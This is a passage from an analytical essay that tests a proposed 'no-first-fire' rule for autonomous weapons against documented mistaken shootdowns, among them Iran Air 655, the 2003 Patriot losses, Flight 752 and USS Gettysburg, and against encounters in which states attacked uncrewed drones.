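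On 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired towards a helicopter from *Vincennes*. The ship and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* approached the gunboats, and two of the boats turned towards them. The Americans took this as a sign of hostile intent, got permission to fire and opened fire. Four minutes later, an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the data tapes from *Vincennes* with the crew's testimony almost minute by minute.

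| Time (UTC) | What the tapes and other records show | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft takes off 47 nautical miles away and sends a civilian code | The crew starts a track and labels it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | The civilian code continues, and one console briefly registers a military code | Crew members report an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | The aircraft is 28 miles away and approaching | The captain tells headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
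| 06:52 | It climbs through 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | It is about 15 miles away and still climbing | An operator starts reporting a descent, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | It is at about 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. No part of the launch was automatic. The captain, Will Rogers, had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide. Rogers was also directing a gun battle at the time. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment across the combat centre.

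The military code probably came from a different aircraft, perhaps a fighter parked at the airfield. The operator had pointed his IFF query there and did not move it as the Airbus flew away. The reported descent is harder to explain, because the operator's screen showed the aircraft climbing. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He testified that he had reacted to reports from people he trusted rather than to the data.

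The *Vincennes* case is a poor example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence, though it is often cited as one. Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew believed a shouting colleague instead. A design flaw in Aegis did contribute, because its large shared displays could not show altitude in real time. But Aegis did not classify the airliner as a fighter, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed it could identify types of aircraft.

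The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correcting any single error would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and not answering. If Crowe was right, better sensors would not have saved the airliner, because the crew was treating an unknown aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, and nothing could have proved otherwise in the time available.

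Another captain, David Carlson, commanded the frigate *Sides* about 18 miles away. He had much the same evidence but later wrote that he had decided the aircraft was not a threat. However, his ship was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

American officials first told the public that the airliner had been diving, had been flying faster than 500 miles an hour and had been outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. ADST, an American diplomatic history project, adds that *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters while it chased the gunboats. A government that has just fired by mistake may therefore unintentionally mislead its rival while the rival is deciding whether to retaliate.

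### The Patriot losses of 2003

Automation bias fits the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq much better. During the invasion in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no general air-defence role in that war.

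The Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said that operators had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. These figures illustrate the base-rate problem from the previous section. The batteries wrongly shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements the Board describes, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft.

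A British inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, that their battery had lost its links to headquarters, and that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed. The crew could have declined to fire. In the F/A-18 case, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody gave an order to fire. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution, and because the system was in automatic mode, it launched as soon as they were ready. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

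If Scharre's account is right, the commander's order set off a launch without authorising it. A rule that counts activation as approval would treat such a launch as authorised. A no-first-fire rule that required explicit authorisation would need controls that prevent an order to get ready from also acting as an order to fire.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The battery had not fired a missile, but the pilot wrongly treated the radar lock as an attack. A no-first-fire rule would forbid a machine to treat a radar lock that way.

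The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also wanted to fix the IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran launched two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

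Iran's own investigators blamed a chain of errors. The crew had moved the launcher, a vehicle-mounted Tor-M1, and had not realigned it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching the capital from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

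According to the investigators, Iranian procedures did not allow an operator who could not reach the centre to fire without an order. This resembles a no-first-fire rule with a lost-link provision, and a frightened operator broke it. A machine with the same rule built into its firing circuit would not have fired on the airliner, because no order came.

This case is a good argument for the rule, although it relies on Iran's account of its own failure. Canadian investigators, who had little access to the evidence, found no sign that the attack was premeditated, but they blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open and for poor control of their air defences. If the target had been a real cruise missile, the same rule would have let it through.

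### USS *Gettysburg*

Three decades of upgrades did not eliminate the problem. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the cruiser *Gettysburg* carried one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, with far better sensors and networks than *Vincennes*. Early on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet.

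The carrier group was under attack at the time. An American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. *Gettysburg*'s crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed and classified the two jets as more cruise missiles.

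Several systems that should have corrected the crew's mistake had failed or were limited. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had broken down repeatedly and that the watch team did not know it was faulty. The data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out. *Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice working around such faults together.

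Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, describes another safeguard in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before each launch, and a friendly reply blocks the launch. According to Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, software faults were holding up some of those replies. The safeguard therefore failed dangerously, because Aegis could still fire when a reply was missing. For a no-first-fire rule, designers should make the weapon hold its fire whenever the check does not work.

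People had chances to intervene as well. Eyer says that one operator identified a jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer did not pass the message on. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but too quietly to be heard over the noise.

The strike group worked by "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless a superior objects. This is much like supervised mode, with a human in place of the machine. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) shows how badly it can work. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, and an airman radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, too late to stop the second missile.

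The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Published accounts do not state which mode Aegis was in, but they treat both launches as his decisions. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire, which probably saved two more people. The public knows about this only because of the other two shots.

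According to TWZ, the Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults.

### Other recent cases

In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, and only a technical fault saved the drone, as Business Insider reports. Three days after the *Gettysburg* incident, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

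In the main Gulf case of 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down American F-15E fighters in the first days of that year's war with Iran. One of the pilots lost another jet to an Iranian missile about a month later, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). *在伊朗被击落的美军飞行员，被曝此前也在科威特遭友军误击* (熊, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, says that three aircraft were lost, all six crew members survived, and a Kuwaiti fighter fired the shots. If a fighter did fire them, this was probably a human error with little automation involved. The case belongs here mainly because a search for accidents with automated defences would otherwise count it as one.

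### Mistaking aircraft for missiles

The better-documented shoot-downs have an awkward feature in common for anyone who wants a machine to fire only second.

| Case | What the crew or software thought it was | Known time to decide | Who authorised the shot | Did it look like a shot already fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | F-14 fighter | Under 1 minute at the end | Captain | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | Patriot crew | Yes |
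| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Not published | Apparently nobody | Yes |
| Flight 752 | Cruise missile | About 10 seconds | Operator, without permission | Yes |
| *Gettysburg* | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Not published | Captain | Yes |

A no-first-fire rule lets a machine respond to incoming fire, and in four of these five cases a crew or its software mistook an aircraft for incoming fire. A machine that made the same error could have shot down all four aircraft without breaking the self-defence or defence-of-others version of the rule. In the fifth case, a human gave the order that the rule would have required.

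So the rule, in its usual wording, would not have prevented any of these losses by itself. It comes closest with Flight 752, which would not have been shot down if the machine had enforced a strict requirement for human approval of every shot. Looser versions of the rule would have allowed a machine to fire without approval because it had apparently detected a missile.

This also weakens the earlier argument that shots are easier to recognise than hostile intent. A rocket launch has a distinctive flash, but a defence often detects a missile only in mid-flight, when it looks like a jet on radar because both are fast-moving objects. Leys's requirement of actual damage would have saved every aircraft in the table. It is a reasonable rule for an expendable patrol boat, but no captain would accept it for a ship with several hundred people aboard, and Iran would hardly have accepted it for Tehran.

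None of these shoot-downs widened a conflict, but this is only somewhat reassuring because just one of them set one hostile state against another. The losses in 2003, 2024 and 2026 were among allies, who had no reason to retaliate. Iran shot down Flight 752 over its own territory, and most of the people aboard were Iranians or of Iranian origin. The exception was Iran Air 655. Iran, exhausted by eight years of war, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later and took its complaint against the United States to the International Court of Justice. According to The Black Vault, the United States eventually settled, paying the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A stronger or angrier government might have retaliated, and one case can't show how often that would happen.

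### Mines in the Corfu Channel

Mines are better evidence of what happens when an automatic weapon strikes a rival in peacetime, and they have existed for much longer.

In May 1946 an Albanian coastal battery fired at two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, but missed. That October, Britain sent four warships through the channel, partly to test whether Albania would fire again. Their crews were at action stations, with the guns unloaded and in the normal peacetime position. They were ready to fire back if the shore batteries opened fire, a shoot-second posture that no one applied to robots until forty years later.

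The batteries did not fire, but two destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines, and 44 sailors died. The crews had prepared to fire back at an attacker, but there was nobody to fire at, and it wasn't clear who had laid the mines. Three weeks later Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent and recovered mines as evidence. It then took the dispute to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice.

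In its 1949 judgment the court did not establish who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because the minelaying could not have happened without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had failed to warn approaching ships. It also held that the October passage was lawful but the minesweeping violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania owed Britain nearly £844,000 and did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

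The duty to warn is the useful part of the judgment for autonomous weapons. A state could be liable for a machine it neither launched nor ordered to fire if it knew the machine endangered passing ships and gave no warning. The judgment does not establish a no-first-fire rule, because the court did not decide whether Albania could lawfully have mined its own waters after a proper warning.

The dispute did not turn into a war, though Albania was small and Britain was still recovering from the last one. A mine did lead to fighting in the Gulf in April 1988, when one laid by Iran badly damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. Four days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms, Iranian ships and aircraft joined the fight, and by the end of the day American forces had sunk or severely damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat, according to the Department of Defense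 inquiry. Nobody on the Iranian side had chosen that ship or that moment, but the United States treated the minelaying itself as the attack. Less than three months later, the memory of that fight helped persuade the crew of *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air 655, that an aircraft from Bandar Abbas could be hostile.

Modern mines are more selective. An influence mine detects a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure wave, and its designers can make it ignore small craft or let several ships pass before it explodes. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War design, detected submarines by sound and then released a homing torpedo. Better recognition reduces the number of wrong targets, but an ordinary mine still fires once, usually at a ship that has not fired at anything. A no-first-fire rule applied to mines would therefore amount to a ban on leaving them armed in peacetime. Mines that an operator can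 arm by remote control could comply, provided the operator did not arm the whole field in advance.

### Coastal missile batteries

People usually order the launch of a coastal missile, so a coastal battery looks easier to bring under a no-first-fire rule. Crowe considered Iran's Silkworm, a Chinese-designed anti-ship missile, the gravest threat in the Gulf because a crew could launch one at a few minutes' notice and it would reach its target in only seconds. In October 1987 Iran fired Silkworms at Kuwait and damaged the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker. The United States responded by attacking an Iranian oil platform. That attack and the US attack that followed the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* later became the subject of the *Oil Platforms* case.

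An operator can approve an anti-ship missile launch without choosing the exact target, because many of these missiles fly to an approximate area and use their own radar to pick a ship there. In July 2006 Hezbollah launched two missiles from the coast of Lebanon. One killed four sailors on the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, whose automatic defences were not switched on. The other reportedly hit a Cambodian-flagged merchant ship. A human had authorised both launches, but presumably not an attack on the merchant ship. A rule that requires explicit approval would therefore have to specify how certain the operator must be about what else is in the area.

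The battery's own defences may be a bigger problem than its missiles. Its crew will expect an enemy to strike them first and can lose the battery within a minute or two of switching on their radar, so they have a strong reason to want an automatic setting.

### The South Korean sentry gun

Claims about what South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot can do vary. Early publicity described a robot that could challenge an intruder, ask for a password and shoot if it did not get the right answer. In 2010, when the army was testing the robots in the demilitarized zone, a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, the manufacturer, said they could not fire automatically at people they detected. Either the software had changed, the company was describing the deployed configuration, or the earlier publicity was exaggerated, and outsiders have not been able to inspect a robot to find out which.

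The evidence is better for the Super aEgis II, a turret made by DoDAAM, a competing South Korean company. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that all its customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the turret can fire. The company had an interest in sounding responsible, but its account is plausible because buyers don't want a gun that shoots their own patrols.

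The border also shows why a military might want a person involved. In June 2024, groups of North Korean soldiers working near the line crossed it several times. South Korean troops broadcast warnings and fired warning shots, and the North Koreans went back. South Korea judged that the crossings were probably accidental, since many of the soldiers were carrying tools. An automated sentry with a simple target profile would have detected only a group of soldiers crossing a military border. Under a no-first-fire rule, it would have needed human approval even to fire warning shots.

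### The shots nobody fired

These cases could be read as showing that human authorisation is close to worthless. People approved or fired most of the mistaken shots with a few seconds to decide, poor information and the fear of being hit, and a no-first-fire rule would recreate those conditions. Adding a person at the end of the process helps little if all their information comes from the same faulty track. The captain of *Vincennes* had a firing key, but his screen gave him no evidence about the airliner that his crew had not already misread.

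The other reading is that crews routinely hold their fire, and that these decisions are rarely investigated. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, American ships in and around the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shoot-down, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. None of these challenges is known to have ended in a shot, although Iran had fought the US Navy in April and American captains had explicit permission to fire first. If that month was typical, crews were deciding to hold their fire about 1,800 times a year.

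Holding fire was sometimes dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after obeying an American ship's instruction to turn. *Stark*'s crew held their fire until two missiles had hit the ship.

The published record is heavily biased towards failure. Navies investigate wrongful shots and ships that failed to defend themselves, but they rarely record cases where an officer decided that a contact was probably an airliner and did nothing. Correct decisions by automatic systems are rarely recorded either. The sample is also mostly American, because the United States publishes more of its inquiries than most countries, though with names and many of the conclusions redacted.

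Counting the cases therefore cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Humans appear in most of the accidents partly because humans approve most of the shots. A fair comparison would need to count the alarms each handled in similar conditions, including those they correctly ignored. Militaries may have some of this data in their logs, but none has published it. The 150 challenges are the closest available figure, but they cover one month in 1988, and no automatic system faced the same aircraft.

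## Case reports: uncrewed patrols that met adversary forces

Forces that attack an uncrewed patrol usually know what they are attacking, unlike the crews who shot down airliners and friendly jets after misidentifying them. Five such attacks since 2016 are fairly well documented. None led to a war, but the governments involved rarely agreed on where the machine was, what it was doing or who had decided to attack it.

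### A glider off Subic Bay

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover an underwater glider, a small uncrewed submersible, when a Chinese navy salvage ship launched a boat and took it. Everything happened within 500 yards, according to the Pentagon's account in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016). The Americans radioed to demand the glider back. The Chinese crew replied that they were returning to normal operations and sailed away.

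The encounter took place about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. In *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, Fravel (2016) points out that this is well outside the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea, and that China's defence ministry did not claim jurisdiction there. But *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), from the state news agency Xinhua, opens by saying that China captured the drone "in its waters".

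The United States said the glider was collecting unclassified data on temperature, salinity and the speed of sound. The Chinese ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect passing ships. That explanation is hard to believe because, according to the Pentagon, the glider was clearly marked and its owners were a few hundred yards away asking for it. The ministry's statement also complained about American military surveys, and opposition to them seems a likelier motive.

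Outsiders still don't know who ordered the seizure. Fravel suspects that China's top leaders may not have approved it, since China gave the glider back so quickly. Lawfare's *Water Wars* describes how the two militaries arranged the return. China handed the glider to an American destroyer on 20 December, near the site of the seizure. Donald Trump, then president-elect, tweeted that China could keep the glider, and there is no public sign that Washington considered using force.

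The Diplomat's *US-China Underwater Drone Incident* (2017) calls the glider "autonomously operating", which is accurate for its steering. The glider followed a programmed course under water, but it was unarmed and had no decisions to make about the Chinese boat.

### The Global Hawk and the strike that never came

Iran shot down a U.S. Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 131 feet, at about four in the morning on 20 June 2019. The drone had been watching the area around the Strait of Hormuz after attacks on oil tankers that Washington blamed on Iran. The U.S. Department of Defense article *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Global Hawk Operating in International Airspace* (2019) puts it 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. Iran's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles, or about 22 kilometres, so on this account the drone was about 12 kilometres outside them.

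Iran published coordinates that placed the drone inside its airspace. The Iran Primer (2019) reproduces a letter to the United Nations in which Iran said the drone was spying with its identification equipment switched off and had ignored repeated radio warnings. In the letter, Iran also claimed self-defence under Article 51. That claim is weak even if the coordinates were right, because an unarmed drone crossing a border is not obviously an armed attack.

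The head of the Revolutionary Guards called the shot a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message". The Americans blamed a Guards unit at Goruk, on the coast, but were not sure that anyone senior had approved it. President Trump thought somebody had made a mistake, and Vice President Mike Pence said he was not convinced the order came from the highest levels. Two days later Amirali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' air and missile forces, suggested that an American general or some operators might have been responsible for the intrusion. Each side thus gave the other's leaders a way to blame a subordinate. Leys expects autonomous weapons to give leaders this kind of excuse, but it was available here even though the drone was remotely piloted and a crew fired the missile.

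The United States prepared to strike Iranian radars and missile batteries at three sites. Trump said that when he asked how many people would die, a general told him 150, and that he stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand because this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The Iran Primer quotes both an official who said planes were already in the air and Trump, who said they were not. The government imposed more sanctions instead, and American newspapers reported a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

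A month later, Trump said an American warship had destroyed an Iranian drone in the strait, and Iran denied having lost one (Vahdat and Rising, 2019, *Trump Says U.S. Destroyed Iranian Drone. Iran Says It Didn’t Happen*). Iran's denial, true or not, meant it did not have to respond. A government would struggle to deny the loss of a crewed aircraft for long, because the crew's families would know they were missing.

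### Nineteen passes over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone southwest of Sevastopol. Sources differ on whether this happened 60 or 120 kilometres from the city, according to *Russian attack on US drone. Day 384 of the war* (2023), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The jets dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it. *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) cites an American official's count of 19 close passes before one jet hit the propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea.

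The United States called the flight routine reconnaissance in international airspace. Russia had declared a restricted zone for its war in Ukraine, and its ambassador said that the drone had entered it and was moving "provocatively" towards Russian territory. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the Russian defence ministry said that the drone manoeuvred sharply and crashed without any contact. The Pentagon then released video from the drone that showed the jets' passes and a damaged propeller.

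The evidence about who made the decision is clearer here than in the other cases, although it comes only from American officials. NBC Washington's *Russian leadership approved aggressive actions of jets that damaged U.S. drone* quotes officials who said that the highest levels of the Kremlin had approved the aggressive flying, apparently to throw the drone off course or disable its sensors, but who were unsure of Vladimir Putin's role. Sources disagree about whether the collision was intentional. OSW thinks the Russians meant to bring the drone down, since the Su-27 is agile enough to do so precisely. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) blames a "lack of competence" and quotes a general who said that both aircraft had nearly crashed. The collision seems more likely to have been an accident during harassment that Moscow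 had approved, because a pilot who wanted to destroy a slow, defenceless drone had safer ways to do it than touching its propeller.

The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone for the first time since October, and their top generals spoke too. The American military sent another Reaper to look at the crash site. It also weighed the value of the flights against the risk of escalation, according to Bertrand, Liebermann and Sciutto (2023), in *Officials*, and then moved them away from Crimea. *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision* (Liebermann and Sciutto, 2023) quotes an official who said the aim was "to avoid being too provocative". Russia benefited from the move without firing a shot. CNN's *New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering* quotes another official, who admitted that the new routes "definitely limit"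 intelligence gathering.

### Kinmen and Poland

In the other two encounters the drones were the intruders, and the defenders fired first.

Taiwan controls Kinmen, a group of islands a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, and China claims it along with the rest of Taiwan. In August 2022, while China held exercises around Taiwan, small civilian drones began flying over Kinmen's garrisons. On 30 August President Tsai Ing-wen told the military to respond firmly, and the defence ministry announced that it would shoot down intruding drones, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan downs ‘Chinese drone’ over outlying islet*. On 1 September soldiers on Lion Islet shot one down. ECCT's *Military shoots down civilian drone*, a note from a European business group in Taiwan, says the soldiers followed a four-step procedure, firing warning flares and live rounds to drive the drone away before shooting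 it down.

China's foreign ministry had dismissed the flights days earlier, saying there was nothing surprising about Chinese drones over Chinese territory. Since Taiwan described the drone as civilian, Beijing had no military loss to respond to, and it is not known to have retaliated. The flights apparently continued. The next day a patrol found food in rubbish bags that it suspected drones had dropped, according to the *Press release of the Kinmen Defense Command* (2022) from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense.

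Kinmen is an example of approval given in advance. The president and the ministry set the policy, and soldiers applied it to a drone that nobody in Taipei had seen. Software could follow the same four steps. The policy was fairly safe because it covered only small drones over a few islets and because a public warning came first.

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, Russian-made drones crossed into undisputed Polish airspace 19 times in seven hours. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Tusk tells Polish parliament that military conflict with Russia closer* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament Polish defences had shot down four of them. Dutch, Italian and German forces helped. Poland's operational commander chose which drones to attack based on whether they could pose a threat, according to MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones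 over Poland* (2025).

Governments disagree about whether the drones entered Poland deliberately. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, reports that the Polish and NATO air forces assessed that the drones had not strayed. Russia denied planning to hit anything in Poland and offered consultations, while its ally Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. US President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and the Polish government publicly disagreed. Nineteen crossings in one night is a lot for a navigation fault, but heavy jamming could affect many drones at once.

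Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which does not commit members to fight, and NATO moved more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. Poland also closed its border with Belarus that week because of a Russian-Belarusian military exercise, but it had announced the closure before the drones arrived.

Early reports overstated the damage the drones had done. A same-day caption in Michigan Public (2025) blamed falling drone debris for wrecking a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. A Polish minister later said that a missile from a Polish fighter jet had probably hit the house. Nobody was hurt. If the missile had killed a family, Poland might have spent days blaming Russia for deaths its own air force had caused, and the pressure to retaliate would have been much greater.

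### When people were aboard

A similar collision to the one over the Black Sea happened between crewed aircraft in April 2001. A Chinese fighter was harassing an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan when the two collided. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died and that the damaged EP-3 had to land on the island. The United States said its plane had been in international airspace, and China objected to American spying so close to its coast. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death.

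Uncrewed aircraft remove the risk to aircrew on only one side when the other side still sends pilots. The Reaper had nobody aboard, but a pilot was flying the Su-27 that hit it. If he had hit the drone a little harder, Russia could have lost an airman too, and the United States might have had to write a similar letter.

A British case from the same sea is an even better comparison. In September 2022 a Russian pilot fired at a British RC-135 surveillance plane with up to 30 people aboard. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this explanation. BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023), citing Western defence sources, reports that the pilot believed he had permission to fire and that his first missile missed. Newsday's *The BBC says a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British* (2023) adds that he had received an ambiguous command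 from the ground and that another airman tried to stop him. The RC-135 intercepts communications, so the British probably did not believe the malfunction explanation. They resumed the flights with fighter escorts.

In January 2016 two US Navy boats armed with machine guns strayed into Iranian waters near Farsi Island in the Persian Gulf, and the Revolutionary Guards detained the ten sailors aboard. The officer in charge later told Navy investigators that he had not wanted to start a war. Iran released all ten sailors within a day, after several calls between the two countries' foreign ministers.

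| Encounter | People directly at risk | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | 24 Americans, 1 Chinese pilot | 1 | Detention, then a letter of regret |
| US sailors, January 2016 | 10 Americans | 0 | Telephone calls and release |
| Glider, December 2016 | None | 0 | Protest and return |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | None | 0 | US prepares a strike, cancels it and adds sanctions |
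| British RC-135, 2022 | Up to 30 British | 0 | Britain accepts Russia's story and adds escorts |
| Kinmen drone, 2022 | None | 0 | No known Chinese retaliation |
| Reaper collision, 2023 | 1 Russian pilot | 0 | Telephone calls, and US drones move away |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Residents below | 0 | NATO consultations and reinforcements |

The crewed encounters in the table stayed peaceful too, so the table doesn't support the view that peace holds because the lost craft are uncrewed. A government is known to have prepared a military attack in only one case, that of the Global Hawk, which had nobody aboard.

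### Why leaders held back

Trump said he cancelled the strike because of casualties. He had made the same point on the day of the shoot-down, when he said that a pilot aboard "would have made a big, big difference". Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and he ordered air strikes on the Iranian-backed militia that he held responsible. This is about the best evidence available that deaths affect the decision to retaliate, since it involves the same president and nearly the same adversary. But it is only one pair of events, and by December he also had six more months of grievances.

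The British case suggests that a government's freedom not to respond depends on whether anyone died. A government is about as free to do nothing after a missile misses an aircraft with 30 people aboard as after a missile destroys a drone, but with a crewed aircraft, avoiding deaths depends on luck.

Governments have also retaliated for drones that hurt nobody, so casualties can't be the whole explanation. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria. Israel bombed the drone's control vehicle, Syrian air defences shot down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel then bombed about a dozen more targets. Israel was already attacking Iranian forces in Syria regularly, so another strike was a small escalation.

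Leaders in most of these encounters also had plenty of time to respond. When Washington heard about the Global Hawk, it had already been shot down, and no second missile was heading for an American target. Trump had about a day, long enough to order a strike, ask a question about it and call it off. The glider dispute lasted five days, and the EP-3 crew's detention lasted 11. The people who fired at Kinmen and over Poland had much less time, but their superiors had already told them what they could shoot at.

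In nearly all of these cases, the governments had time to respond and no one had died, so the cases cannot separate the effects of the two. The EP-3 collision comes closest to doing so, because a man died and the two governments still negotiated a way out over 11 days. This suggests that time mattered more, but China also held 24 Americans and had good reason to think it was winning.

The governments also had motives for restraint that were unrelated to whether the machine had a crew. Trump said that he wanted to get out of "endless wars". The Biden administration was trying to avoid fighting Russia, and Iran was about to receive sanctions relief under the nuclear deal when it freed the sailors. Disagreement about location may also have helped, because a government that privately doubts its own claim about where an incident happened is less willing to fight over it.

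### Machines that could not shoot back

None of these machines fired, so in that sense they all complied with a no-first-fire rule. The glider and the Global Hawk had no weapons, and Rosa Hernández describes the Reaper as unarmed. The drones over Poland were mostly cheap decoys on programmed routes. The encounters therefore show how people react to attacks on machines, but not what happens when a machine attacks, which is what the rule covers.

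Operators on the ground flew both the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Reaper's crew watched the Russian jets make repeated passes and could interpret these as harassment rather than an attack. The Russians could assume that a person controlled the drone and did not want a war. They would have less reason to assume this about an armed autonomous drone, since even its owner may not know when it will fire first. Leys adds that a perfectly predictable drone would be vulnerable to a more adaptable opponent. A fighter pilot who could not predict the drone's behavior might stay farther away, which would be safer, but he might also fire from a distance.

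If an autonomous combat drone had been escorting the Global Hawk with permission to defend others, it would have treated the Iranian missile as the first shot and attacked the launcher within a minute or two, probably killing some of the crew. That attack would have fully complied with the drone's no-first-fire rule. Instead of deciding whether to cancel a strike, Trump would first have had to decide that night how to respond to whatever Iran did next.

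The escort would have held its fire under the self-defence version of the rule, because the missile was not aimed at it, and also under the version that requires a human to approve every shot. Either version would have left the decision to officials in Washington, who took a day to reach the right answer. This is a strong argument against letting armed machines defend other machines, even if letting them defend a vessel with a crew looks reasonable.

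The rule could also apply to the side that attacked the drone. If Iran's battery had been automatic, the rule would have required an Iranian officer to approve the missile. Iran might still have fired, since the Guards say they did so on purpose, but Pence would have had no reason to wonder whether the attack was intentional.

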